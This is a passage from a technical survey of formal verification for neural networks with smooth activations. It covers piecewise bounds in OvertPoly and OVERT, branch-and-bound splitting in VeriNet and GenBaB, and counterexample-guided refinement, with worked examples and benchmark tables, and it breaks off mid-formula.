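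OvertPoly bounds functions such as v cos(ψ), the forward motion of a car with speed v and heading ψ. It lays a grid over the possible values of v and ψ and stores a lower and an upper bound at each grid point. For a sum of two functions, it adds their bounds. For a product, the simplest rule applies interval arithmetic in each grid cell and keeps the weakest bound wherever cells meet. A tighter rule uses McCormick envelopes, four planes that enclose the product of two variables on a rectangle. If x ≥ a and y ≥ b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives one of the lower planes, xy ≥ ay + bx − ab. In a five-step test on a car, the envelopes reduced the volume of the reachable set by 56% and raised the runtime from 20 to 24 seconds.

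OvertPoly's encoding extends the convex-combination form to more dimensions. It cuts each rectangle of the grid into two triangles, gives each grid point a weight, and uses one binary variable per triangle. Only the corners of the selected triangle may have positive weight. With five breakpoints for each of two variables, the grid has 16 rectangles, so one function needs 32 binaries. With three variables, the grid has 64 boxes, and each splits into at least five tetrahedra, so the function needs at least 320 binaries. An optional logarithmic version would need 5 binaries for the two-variable grid and 9 for the three-variable grid, but the number of continuous variables would still grow with the grid.

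OvertPoly also records which variables depend on which others and leaves irrelevant parts out of each MILP. Akinwande and colleagues compared it with OVERT's verification package and with CORA, a tool that propagates curved sets through the system step by step. CORA could not verify the last two problems:

| Problem | OvertPoly: time, volume | OVERT: time, volume | CORA: time, volume |
|---|---|---|---|
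| Pendulum | 1.1 s, 0.0527 | 0.7 s, 0.0524 | 0.7 s, 1.84 |
| Distance keeping | 12 s, 0.0134 | 111 s, 0.0132 | 4.8 s, 684,000 |
| TORA | 562 s, 0.666 | 984 s, 0.643 | not verified, 603 |
| Car | 3,941 s, 0.0000156 | 16,348 s, 0.0000098 | not verified |

The volumes are for the final reachable sets, so smaller is better. OvertPoly was about nine times as fast as OVERT on distance keeping and four times as fast on the car, where its final set was about 60% larger. On the other two problems, its final sets were within 4% of OVERT's in volume.

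The gain on distance keeping seems to come from leaving out irrelevant variables, not from the new bounds. With those variables included, OvertPoly took 186 seconds, longer than OVERT. The car is a better test of the bounds because its equations contain products, which OVERT has to turn into logarithms and exponentials. TORA's only nonlinear term is one sine, and the two tools' results were much closer on it.

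The TORA runs also support the earlier observation about the controller. Akinwande and colleagues trained a new controller with the same three layers of 100 neurons and left the dynamics unchanged, and OvertPoly's time fell from 562 seconds to about 2. They conclude that the network accounted for most of the original solving time. The bounds on the dynamics also contribute to solving time. Switching only those bounds to the logarithmic encoding reduced the time on the original TORA problem from 520 to 354 seconds, in runs that used tighter pre-activation intervals for the controller.

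### Growth with the time horizon

A multi-step model grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers, so if one step needs b binary variables, k steps need about kb. Solving time can grow much faster, because each extra binary variable can double the number of subproblems.

The TORA results suggest how much time multi-step queries add. In the original experiments, OVERT took over 18 hours for 15 steps of T3, with multi-step queries at steps 5, 10 and 15. In the later comparison, it took 984 seconds for 20 steps with a controller of the same size, using only one-step boxes. The two runs used different machines, but hardware is unlikely to explain a more than 65-fold difference in time. The one-step boxes were also tight enough to prove that all four state variables stay between −2 and 2. Multi-step queries are therefore worth trying only after one-step boxes have failed, as they did on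 the pendulum.

Akinwande and colleagues measured the growth more directly on a model of an aircraft's orientation with six state variables. They increased the query length from 1 to 20 steps and recorded the cumulative solving time. OVERT had taken more than three hours by the third step, while OvertPoly took less than three hours for all 20. But at 20 steps, OVERT's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller. OvertPoly's combined bounds lose some precision at every step, and these losses compound over a long horizon.

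A verifier can limit the growth by resetting more often. Sidrane and colleagues did this on the harder problems, using queries of five steps for TORA and the car, compared with ten for the pendulum. Each reset brings back some of the wrapping effect, so the user has to choose the query length as well as the number of pieces before the solver starts.

### Controllers with smooth activations

All of these results are for ReLU controllers. OVERT can treat a tanh or sigmoid neuron the same way as a sine in the dynamics, and Sidrane and colleagues tried this once. They trained a pendulum controller with one layer of 25 tanh neurons, deliberately smaller than their other networks, and ran multi-step queries at steps 10 and 20. The reachable sets stayed close to the region that simulated trajectories covered. This shows that the bounds remain tight when every neuron is approximated, at least in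 a small network. Sidrane and colleagues give no runtime for the trial and expect the approach to scale less well than with ReLU networks.

The number of binaries supports that expectation. If each bound on tanh has four pieces, as in the printed example, OVERT's encoding uses 16 binaries per neuron. A layer of 25 neurons then needs 400 per step, or 4,000 for a ten-step query. The S1 controller has twice as many neurons but needs at most 500 over ten steps. The finding that extra pieces hardly slow the solver may not carry over to tanh controllers either, because it comes from systems with a few curved functions per step, all in the dynamics, whereas every neuron in a tanh controller is a curved function.

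OvertPoly does not fill this gap because it accepts only ReLU controllers. The aircraft benchmark came with a sigmoid controller, and Akinwande and colleagues trained a ReLU network to replace it.

*Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) extends fixed bounds to tanh and sigmoid controllers. The method works backwards from the unsafe states, computing at each step a set that contains every state that could lead to them. If none of these sets overlaps the starting states at any step up to the horizon, the system is safe for that long. The sets are represented as hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous variables between −1 and 1, binary variables and linear equations. Checking whether two hybrid zonotopes overlap requires solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

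For each activation, Zhang and colleagues use either OVERT's bounds, modified so that the upper and lower bounds share their breakpoints, or secants with an error band of constant height. On [−π/2, π/2] with four pieces, OVERT's bounds for tanh take 16 continuous variables and 10 equations, while the looser constant-height band takes 12 continuous variables and 9 equations. Both use one binary variable per piece, so a layer of 25 tanh neurons would need 100 binaries per step instead of 400.

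In a backward computation, a previous state could at first be anywhere in the allowed domain, so Zhang and colleagues narrow the ranges by running the whole computation several times. After each round, they solve two MILPs for every variable that enters a nonlinear term in the dynamics to find its smallest and largest possible values, then bound the dynamics again on these narrower ranges. Each round takes extra time but can tighten the sets. The bounds inside the controller do not change between rounds, because the algorithm builds the controller's set only once, over the full domain. The breakpoints on each tanh curve therefore stay fixed even when the relevant states occupy only a small part of that domain.

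## Splitting activation intervals during branch-and-bound

With a fixed partition, the verifier must decide where accuracy matters before the search begins, whereas adaptive splitting lets it decide during the search, using the bounds it has computed so far. Each split creates a new breakpoint only in the branch that needs it. This differs from branching in a MILP solver, which chooses among existing pieces, and from refinement that restarts the solver with a finer model.

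To prove that f(x) < c for every x in the input set, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a pre-activation interval [l, u] for every neuron, and one line above and one line below the activation on that interval.
2. Combine the lines into an upper bound on the output. If the bound is below c, the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise, choose a neuron and a point p inside its interval, and create one subproblem with z in [l, p] and another with z in [p, u].
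4. In each subproblem, compute new lines for the chosen neuron, update the intervals of other neurons if that is affordable, and bound the output again.
5. Discard every subproblem whose bound is below c, and return to step 3 with one of the others.

Every input belongs to at least one of the two subproblems in step 3, so the property holds once no subproblems remain. The search can also end with a real counterexample or a timeout.

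### From two lines per neuron to an output bound

Step 2 is fast because each neuron has only two bounding lines. The verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each activation that has a positive weight with its upper line and each one with a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a linear expression in that layer's pre-activations, which are themselves weighted sums of the activations one layer earlier. Repeating the substitution eventually leaves a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box has a simple formula. According to Kern and colleagues, this back-substitution is significantly more efficient than a linear-programming solver working with the same lines and, under mild conditions, gives the same bound.

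In the two-neuron network, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [−2, 2], the bound has to fall below 0.35. The lines with the smallest area between line and curve are

a₁ ≤ 0.412 + 0.353z₁ on [−4, 4]

a₂ ≥ −0.199 + 0.582z₂ on [−2, 2]

Since z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x, substituting them gives f(x) ≤ 0.611 + 0.124x, which reaches about 0.86 at x = 2.

A better upper line is the tangent to the first neuron's curve at z₁ ≈ 1.23, which gives a₁ ≤ 0.485 + 0.291z₁. Its slope is half that of the second neuron's lower line, so the terms in x cancel and leave f(x) ≤ 0.684 for every x. This is the maximum over the convex hulls of the two curves, so no other choice of single lines can give a tighter bound.

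Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN find good slopes by gradient descent on the output bound. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive a formula that gives the intercept of a tangent to the sigmoid directly from its slope, so the optimiser adjusts only the slope. Their method takes 300 gradient steps and, after each one, moves any slope outside its valid range back to the edge. They apply it only at the root of the search, before any split, where the relaxation is generally loosest. Even a tight relaxation at the root may be too weak to decide whether the property holds, as they note, and it is too weak for the two-neuron network.

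### Proving the two-neuron property

Suppose the verifier always splits the second neuron, recomputes the first neuron's interval after each split, and uses the best lines in every subproblem. Three splits then prove the property:

| Interval for z₂ | Interval for z₁ | Bound on the output | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] | 0.684 | split at 0 |
| [−2, 0] | [−4, 0] | 0.267 | discard |
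| [0, 2] | [0, 4] | 0.549 | split at 1 |
| [1, 2] | [2, 4] | 0.202 | discard |
| [0, 1] | [0, 2] | 0.382 | split at 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | 0.301 | discard |
| [0.5, 1] | [1, 2] | 0.312 | discard |

In the last row, both intervals lie to the right of zero, where tanh is concave, so the best lower line for the second neuron is the secant, 0.462 + 0.599(x − 0.5), and the best upper line for the first neuron is a tangent. The difference between tanh(2x) and the secant is largest at x ≈ 0.605, where their slopes are equal. The difference there is 0.837 − 0.525 = 0.312, and the tangent to tanh(2x) at that point gives the same bound for every other x in the interval.

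The four discarded parts cover the whole input range, so the output never exceeds about 0.312. The true maximum is 0.3003. With a threshold of 0.31, which the 24-piece MILP could not decide, three of the four parts would still be discarded. Splitting the fourth, [0.5, 1], at 0.75 gives bounds of 0.304 and 0.270, which completes the proof.

This example is unusually easy because the network has only one input. Since z₂ = x, splitting the second neuron is the same as splitting the input range. With hundreds of inputs, the condition z ≥ p cuts the input region along a slanted or curved surface, which may not narrow the range of any single input. The number of subproblems can also grow exponentially. If a proof must check every combination of k intervals for each of N neurons, it has kᴺ subproblems.

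### How one split affects other neurons

Splitting one neuron's interval can tighten the bounds on every later neuron, even those the verifier has not split. Suppose a third tanh neuron has input 3a₂. When z₂ ranges over [−2, 2], the third neuron's input interval is about [−2.89, 2.89], and even the best bounding lines allow outputs from −0.31 to 0.31 when its input is 0. In the subproblem with z₂ in [0, 2], the input interval shrinks to about [0, 2.89], and the lines can meet the curve at 0.

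To get this benefit, the verifier has to compute new intervals for the later layers, and each one requires its own back-substitution. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) points out that hidden neurons typically outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all of their intervals in every subproblem takes far more time than the tighter lines save. Existing implementations therefore usually compute the intervals once, before the search, and reuse them.

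A split also removes inputs, which can tighten neurons in the same layer or an earlier one. However, *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a simple bound-propagation pass cannot exploit this, because it bounds each neuron independently. Consider the part with z₂ in [0, 0.5], and suppose the first neuron keeps its original interval, [−4, 4]. With the smallest-area line for the first neuron and the secant for the second, back-substitution gives

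f(x) ≤ 0.412 − 0.218x

A simple pass maximises this expression over the original input range and gets 0.849 at x = −2, even though every input in this part is at least 0.

A Lagrange multiplier corrects this. Because z₂ ≥ 0 in this part, adding βz₂ with any β ≥ 0 cannot lower the right-hand side, so the bound stays valid. With β = 0.218, the terms in x cancel and the bound becomes 0.412. In the name α,β-CROWN, β refers to these multipliers and α to the adjustable lines.

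The multiplier recovers much of the loss, but 0.412 is still above 0.35, and no other lines can lower it while the first neuron keeps the interval [−4, 4]. The part with z₂ in [−2, 0] also remains unproved, at 0.526. Splitting the first neuron at 0 in each part completes the proof, for a total of five splits instead of three. Keeping old intervals therefore makes each subproblem faster to solve but can require more of them.

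Zhou and colleagues offer a compromise called "relaxed clipping", which uses the split condition to shrink the input box and then evaluates each neuron's stored linear bounds on the smaller box. Suppose two inputs lie in [−1, 1] and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Neither input can then be negative, so each input's interval shrinks to [0, 1], and the interval of another neuron with pre-activation x₁ + 2x₂ shrinks from [−3, 3] to [0, 3]. Their "complete clipping" takes more computation but applies the split condition directly to the neuron's bounds, which gives the exact interval, [1, 3].

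For a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues say a full update can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored bounds takes 0.3 seconds. In some of their tests, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. In the two-neuron network, relaxed clipping would recover the three-split proof, because z₂ ≥ 0 means x ≥ 0, which immediately narrows the first neuron's interval.

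### VeriNet

VeriNet applied adaptive splitting to sigmoid and tanh networks early on. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, compute for each neuron the upper and lower lines that minimise the area to the curve, and prove which line is best in each case. For the upper line, the choice is:

- the secant through both ends of the interval, if it stays above the curve;
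- otherwise the tangent at the midpoint, if that stays above the curve;
- otherwise the tangent that passes through the curve's left end point.

The upper tangent through the curve's left endpoint has no closed formula, so VeriNet approaches its point of contact iteratively from the right. For tanh on [−4, 4], it starts at 4 and moves to 1.317, 1.115 and then 1.111. The tangent at each of these points is a valid upper bound, so stopping early only makes the bound looser.

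VeriNet passes the resulting output bounds to a linear-programming solver, which looks for an input that might violate the property. If the solver finds one, VeriNet runs it through the real network. If the violation is spurious, a gradient search starts from that input and looks for a real violation nearby. VeriNet splits a neuron only if this search fails.

To choose which neuron to split, VeriNet estimates how far the output bounds would move if each neuron's activation went from its lower line to its upper line, and picks the one with the largest effect. It then splits that neuron's interval at the point where the activation is halfway between its values at the two ends. In the two-neuron network, the lines are 0.82 apart for the first neuron and 0.40 apart for the second, so VeriNet would split the first neuron first, at 0. After a split, it recomputes only the intervals in later layers.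 It also passes the split condition to the solver, which can then rule out inputs that violate it.

Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that VeriNet always reaches an answer on ReLU networks, given enough time, because splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves no relaxation error. For sigmoid and tanh they prove only soundness, and that proof ignores rounding errors.

VeriNet's developers tested it on a sigmoid and a tanh network, each with 3,000 hidden neurons and trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. With an hour per image, VeriNet proved significantly more cases than DeepPoly, a verifier that also bounds each activation function with one line above and one below but never splits. The developers think VeriNet's better lines most likely explain the gain, so the experiment gives little evidence about the value of splitting itself.

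### GenBaB

GenBaB, the framework by Shi and colleagues, bounds every subproblem by back-substitution with adjustable lines instead of a linear-programming solver, and includes the split conditions through Lagrange multipliers. The subproblems differ only in their intervals, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many at once. GenBaB keeps the open subproblems in main memory, loads as many as fit onto the GPU, splits each one, and puts the parts it could not prove back in main memory.

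During the search, GenBaB updates only the split neuron's interval and reuses all the others from the initial pass. Later neurons therefore do not get the benefit described above, but reusing their intervals keeps the memory for each subproblem close to that of an ordinary run of the network.

Computing the exact effect of every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. It stores the linear bounds that the initial pass produced for each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. To score a candidate neuron, it carries the new lines back from the layer after the split to that neuron, then uses the stored bounds to go directly to the inputs without passing through the layers in between. An older rule for ReLU networks stops before reaching the inputs and ignores the remaining linear terms.

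GenBaB takes the split point from a table computed before verification. For each interval [l, u], the table holds the point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on [l, p] and [p, u]. It covers about half a million intervals, with endpoints between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. During the search, GenBaB uses the entry for the closest interval, or the midpoint if that entry gives no valid point. Filling the table took 49 seconds for the sigmoid and 55 for tanh, and GenBaB reuses the same table for every property of a network.

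The table fixes candidate split points, but whether GenBaB uses them, and in which branches, depends on the output bounds it finds. For a tanh neuron that starts with the interval [−2, 2], for example, the area rule puts the first split at 0 and the split of [0, 2] near 0.90.

Minimising the area does not necessarily minimise the number of splits. In the two-neuron example, after the split at 0, the part [0, 2] still has to be divided. With the first neuron's interval recomputed as before, the possible rules give these bounds:

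| Rule for splitting [0, 2] | Split point | Bound on the left | Bound on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between activation values (VeriNet) | 0.53 | 0.304 | 0.3502 |
| Smallest area (GenBaB) | 0.90 | 0.364 | 0.231 |
| Midpoint | 1 | 0.382 | 0.202 |
| Chosen for this property | 0.80 | 0.347 | 0.259 |

The first three rules each leave one part above 0.35, though only slightly with VeriNet's rule. Splitting at 0.80 would finish the proof immediately, but finding that point requires knowing how the two neurons interact, and each of these rules uses information about only one neuron.

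### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

Shi and colleagues used a training method that makes networks more robust to train six sigmoid and tanh networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The property to verify is that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 does not alter the classification. They removed the images that CROWN, a bound-propagation method with fixed lines, could verify, and those for which a gradient-based attack found a counterexample. The counts below are therefore out of 100 relatively hard cases per network, each with a limit of 300 seconds on a single GPU. "4×100" means four layers of 100 neurons.

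| Network | Adjustable lines, no splitting | Basic splitting | With GenBaB's choice of neuron | With its split points as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Basic splitting uses the older rule for choosing neurons and always splits at the midpoint. Over the six networks, adjusting the lines alone verifies 157 of the 600 cases, and full GenBaB verifies 255. Of the 98 additional cases, basic splitting accounts for 23, the better choice of neuron for 71, and the precomputed split points for only 4. For sigmoid and tanh, the choice of neuron therefore matters far more than the choice of split point. The midpoint is a reasonable fallback, and the table of precomputed split points is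 worth having mainly because it takes less than a minute to compute.

Splitting helps less on larger networks. It roughly doubles the number of verified cases on the two 4×100 networks, but adds only 8 on the sigmoid network with 500 neurons per layer and only 4 on the six-layer tanh network. Increasing the permitted change to each pixel reduces the benefit less than increasing the network size does. At 8/255, splitting raises the count from 16 to 37 on the 4×100 sigmoid network and from 11 to 19 on the tanh network.

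A second experiment, which allows comparison with other verifiers, used older MNIST networks trained without regard to robustness and the first 100 test images, unfiltered. PRIMA tightens the relaxation by bounding several neurons jointly, but like DeepPoly it does not split. The last column excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample, so no sound verifier can verify more images than it lists.

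| Network | DeepPoly | PRIMA | VeriNet | Adjustable lines, no splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 30 | 53 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 43 | 73 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 38 | 56 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 30 | 51 | – | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 38 | 61 | 31 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 39 | 68 | 30 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
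| Tanh 9×100 | 18 | 52 | 16 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 16 | 30 | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |

VeriNet's column has gaps because Shi and colleagues could not obtain a commercial solver licence. They took the DeepPoly and PRIMA figures from an earlier publication, so the table compares what the tools can prove but not their speed.

Splitting raised the number of proofs across the eight networks from 553 to 585 and left 181 cases undecided. It added no proofs on two of the networks. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds on the remaining images are too loose for splitting to tighten enough within the time limit, possibly because of how the networks were trained.

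VeriNet's tanh results show that splitting does not make up for poor lines. On each of the three fully connected tanh networks, VeriNet verified between 16 and 31 images. This was fewer than DeepPoly and less than half as many as the adjustable lines, neither of which used splitting here. On the sigmoid networks, where VeriNet's initial bounds seem to be better, it matched or beat PRIMA.

Shi and colleagues also list results for a version of the verifier Marabou that uses spurious counterexamples to refine its model of the sigmoid. It verified 65, 75 and 63 images on three of the sigmoid networks, but the 96 reported for the 9×100 network exceeds the limit of 92. Either at least four of those 96 proofs are wrong or the two experiments differed.

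Shi and colleagues plot the number of verified cases against the time allowed. They do not report average running times, because a verifier that solves harder cases will have a higher average. With splitting, the count keeps rising as the time limit increases, whereas without it the count levels off early because the method has no further steps to run.

Among the fully connected networks that Shi and colleagues tested, those with sine activations gained the most. On a 4×100 sine network trained on CIFAR-10, adjustable lines alone verified 4 of 100 cases, and GenBaB verified 60. On sine networks with 200 and 500 neurons per layer, the number verified rose from 2 to 35 and from 4 to 22. A sine rises and falls repeatedly, so on an interval several periods wide, the best pair of lines is close to the constants −1 and 1 and barely depends on the input. Splitting can isolate a stretch where the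 sine only rises or only falls, and two lines follow it closely there. Sigmoid and tanh always rise, so a single pair of lines already captures part of their shape, and splitting improves the bounds less. Even on the 4×100 sine network, most of the improvement came from how GenBaB chooses which neuron to split. Basic splitting verified 9 cases, GenBaB's choice of neuron raised this to 56, and the precomputed split points raised it to 60.

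## Refining the partition between solver runs

Adaptive splitting needs a solver that can compute new bounds in the middle of its search. A standard MILP solver keeps the constraints it receives at the start, so a verifier that relies on one has to refine between runs. The procedure is a refinement loop:

1. Bound each activation with a few pieces and run the solver.
2. If no point in the model violates the property, the proof is finished.
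3. Otherwise, run the input of the returned violation through the real network. If the output violates the property there too, the property is false.
4. If the violation is spurious, add pieces and return to step 1.

Researchers in software verification call this counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR.

The main design choice is where to add pieces. Uniform refinement narrows the pieces of every neuron. Targeted refinement adds pieces only at neurons whose values in the spurious violation do not match the activation function, and only near those values. In both cases the new pieces apply throughout the next run, whereas a split inside a search tree affects only one branch. A breakpoint that helps in one small part of the input region therefore enlarges the model for the whole region.

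### Refining where the violation occurred

The two-neuron network f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), on [−2, 2] with threshold 0.35, illustrates targeted refinement. Suppose each neuron starts with one inner breakpoint, at 0. On each piece, a secant bounds the curve on one side, and the tangents at the piece's two ends bound it on the other. After a spurious violation, the verifier adds a breakpoint at each neuron's pre-activation in that violation.

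| Run | Pieces | MILP's maximum | Returned x | Real output at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 2 | 0.755 | 0.50 | 0.299 |
| 2 | 3 + 3 | 0.443 | −0.89 | −0.235 |
| 3 | 4 + 4 | 0.442 | 0.78 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 5 + 5 | 0.319 | – | – |

The fourth run proved the property with 10 pieces, compared with the 24 equal pieces of the fixed partition. The third run made almost no progress because the breakpoints added before it removed a spurious violation at a negative x but left another, nearly as large, at a positive x.

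This loop always ends if the property holds with some margin. The bounds meet the curve at every breakpoint, and the slopes of tanh and of its bounds all lie between 0 and 1, so at a distance d from a breakpoint, a neuron's value can be wrong by at most d. If both neurons were within 0.0248 of a breakpoint, a violation would require a real output of at least 0.35 − 0.0496 = 0.3004, which is above the true maximum of 0.3003. Every spurious violation therefore adds a breakpoint, for at least one neuron, that is more than 0.0248 from all of that neuron's existing breakpoints. The two intervals have a total length of 12, which leaves room for about 480 such breakpoints. The loop could need that many runs, although here it took four.

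Burlacu, Geißler and Schewe developed adaptively refined MILPs for general nonlinear optimisation. A verifier can also choose which neurons to refine by their influence on the output, without using a particular violation. Ladner and Althoff do this for set-based verification, which carries a set of possible values through the network layer by layer. Without splitting the set, they use sensitivity analysis to reduce the approximation error neuron by neuron until the property holds or the number of iterations reaches a limit.

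### Uniform steps

Refinement loops for neural networks go back to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, calls the 2010 paper the seminal contribution to the field.

Pulina and Tacchella bounded each activation by constants instead of sloping lines. As Schwartz and colleagues describe the method, it divides every activation's domain into pieces of a single width p. Since sigmoid and tanh are increasing, the values at the two ends of a piece bound the function between them:

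φ(q) ≤ a ≤ φ(q + p) for z in [q, q + p]

A solver called HySAT then searched the resulting combinations of linear constraints for an unsafe output. If it found a spurious violation, the verifier reduced p for the whole network and tried again. Pulina and Tacchella called their method counterexample-triggered rather than counterexample-guided. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post about the paper, explains that the spurious violation shows that the model needs refining but does not influence where it is refined.

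Constant steps need many more pieces than sloping lines. Encoding them in a MILP for the two-neuron network and halving p after each failure gives these results:

| Width p | Pieces | MILP's maximum | Excess over the true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 0.924 | 0.624 |
| 0.25 | 48 | 0.635 | 0.335 |
| 0.125 | 96 | 0.459 | 0.159 |
| 0.0625 | 192 | 0.376 | 0.075 |
| 0.03125 | 384 | 0.337 | 0.037 |

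With sloping lines, 24 pieces of width 0.5 gave a maximum of 0.322, better than the result with 384 constant steps. The first run is especially loose because both neurons have a breakpoint at x = 0. There, the model can use the piece to the right of 0 for the first neuron and the piece to the left for the second, which allows an output of 0.462 + 0.462.

Pulina and Tacchella tested their loop on a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's tip from the angles of its six joints. They checked whether the predicted position stays within a safe region. The network had only three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples. They also added spurious violations to the training data and retrained the network, which brought its range of outputs closer to the safe range. According to the blog post, it is hard to imagine this repair procedure being practical for networks that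 take a long time to train, because it retrains the network repeatedly.

Solving was also a bottleneck. HySAT is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches over true-or-false choices and checks whether the corresponding arithmetic constraints are consistent. *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Tacchella, 2011) evaluated the best SMT solvers of the time on network verification problems and found the encodings hard enough to limit verification in practice.

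Later work on iSAT, a successor to HySAT, suggests that approximating the sigmoid in advance was part of the problem. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of handling the sigmoid: approximating it, building it from arithmetic operations that iSAT already supported, and adding a dedicated procedure to iSAT for narrowing the sigmoid's input and output intervals. The approximation clearly performed worst, and the dedicated procedure was at least as good as the arithmetic version on every benchmark.

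### Bounds through the spurious point

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use the violation to decide where to refine. They verify that image classifiers withstand changes such as fog, blur or shearing. These changes are hard to describe with equations, so they feed the classifier images from a second network trained to produce altered images. The verifier then checks a range of settings for that network. Its hidden neurons are all ReLUs, and it has one sigmoid per output value, 784 for the MNIST digits and 3,072 for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

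The loop starts with one line above and one line below each sigmoid. The verifier Marabou then searches for a violation, treating the ReLUs exactly. Suppose it returns one in which some sigmoid has input p and output q, but the true output φ(p) is higher than q. Wu and colleagues add a lower bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the curve at p:

a ≥ φ(p) + β(z − p) for z ≤ p

a ≥ φ(p) + γ(z − p) for z > p

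A violation above the curve gets an upper bound in the same way. The slopes β and γ depend on how the curve bends. If it is convex over the whole interval, the tangent at p serves as both pieces. If it is concave, the pieces are secants from p to the ends of the interval. The secants allow any output above the lower of the two lines, so the solver must consider two cases, while a tangent adds only one ordinary inequality.

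If the interval contains the inflection point, one of the two slopes is harder to find. Wu and colleagues use a simple formula and acknowledge that a search could find a better slope. The difference can be large. In the two-neuron network, the convex hulls of the curves allow a maximum output of 0.684, reached at z₂ = 0.614 with the second neuron's value well below its curve. For the left-hand piece of the new bound, the formula gives β ≈ 2.23, which lowers the maximum only to 0.658. The best valid slope, about 0.92, would lower it to 0.544.

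Wu and colleagues prove that their loop is sound and that each refinement excludes the spurious violation that prompted it. This does not guarantee that the loop ends, since the next violation may be very close to the last. The argument for the simpler MILP loop does not apply here, because the formula's slope grows without limit as p approaches the inflection point from the right. Near that point, the new bound may tighten only a very small part of the interval.

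A single violation can involve hundreds of incorrect sigmoid values, but correcting one of them is enough to exclude the violation. Wu and colleagues add at most 30 bounds in the first round and double this limit in each later round.

The experiments measured the largest range of image changes, δ, that each method could verify for 100 correctly classified images, increasing δ in steps of 0.02 and allowing 20 minutes per attempt. The values below are averages over the networks for each dataset. The times are for the largest δ each method verified, so the refinement loop's times are for harder problems.

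| | Fixed lines | Fixed lines, with search over ReLUs | Refinement loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six pairs of networks | 0.091 | 0.124 (37 s) | 0.136 (144 s) |
| CIFAR-10, four pairs of networks | 0.162 | 0.212 (18 s) | 0.227 (113 s) |

Refining the sigmoids increased δ by 5% to 13%, depending on the networks. This is less than the gain from searching over the ReLUs, which needs no refinement. Verifying the largest ranges took about one round of refinement on average for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues also tried giving every sigmoid fine piecewise-linear bounds from the start and report that this was much slower. This is direct evidence against a fine fixed partition, but it comes from networks with hundreds or thousands of sigmoids in one layer, few of which need refining.

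The same loop produced the Marabou results that Shi and colleagues list alongside GenBaB's for networks with sigmoids in every hidden layer. For these results, Wu and colleagues started from PRIMA's joint bounds instead of single lines. Out of 99 images per network, refinement verified 13 more than PRIMA alone on the 6×100 network, 10 more on 6×200 and 7 more on the convolutional network, and average times rose by 12% to 57%. The reported gain on the 9×100 network is much larger but depends on the doubtful count of 96.

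### Step-Env and asymptotic completeness

Constant steps have recently returned for a different reason. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) aim to run verification on Ising machines, which search for good settings of many interacting two-valued variables, called spins. These machines need several spins to represent a continuous number. A constant step reduces the number of spins needed, because choosing the piece also fixes the bound on the activation.

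The Step-Env model divides each neuron's pre-activation interval into κ equal pieces and bounds the activation on each piece by its smallest and largest values. For a given input, it carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, choosing between them by the sign of each weight. The solver then minimises the resulting lower bound on the classification margin over all permitted inputs. If this minimum is positive, the classifier is robust.

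The gap between upper and lower step bounds shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces, while the gap between sloping bounds shrinks with the square of the width. To bound tanh on [−3, 3] within 0.01, each step can rise by at most 0.01. Tanh rises by 1.99 over that interval, so even optimal placement takes 200 steps, compared with 12 sloping pieces. Li and colleagues use a logarithmic encoding that reduces the number of binary variables to 8 for 200 steps and 4 for 12 sloping pieces, but it still needs a continuous weight for every step.

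Li and colleagues prove that if no piece is wider than Δ, the minimum margin that Step-Env computes is within CΔ of the true one, where

C = 2 Σₗ Mₗ · Πᵣ₍ᵣ>ₗ₎ Mᵣ‖Wᵣ‖

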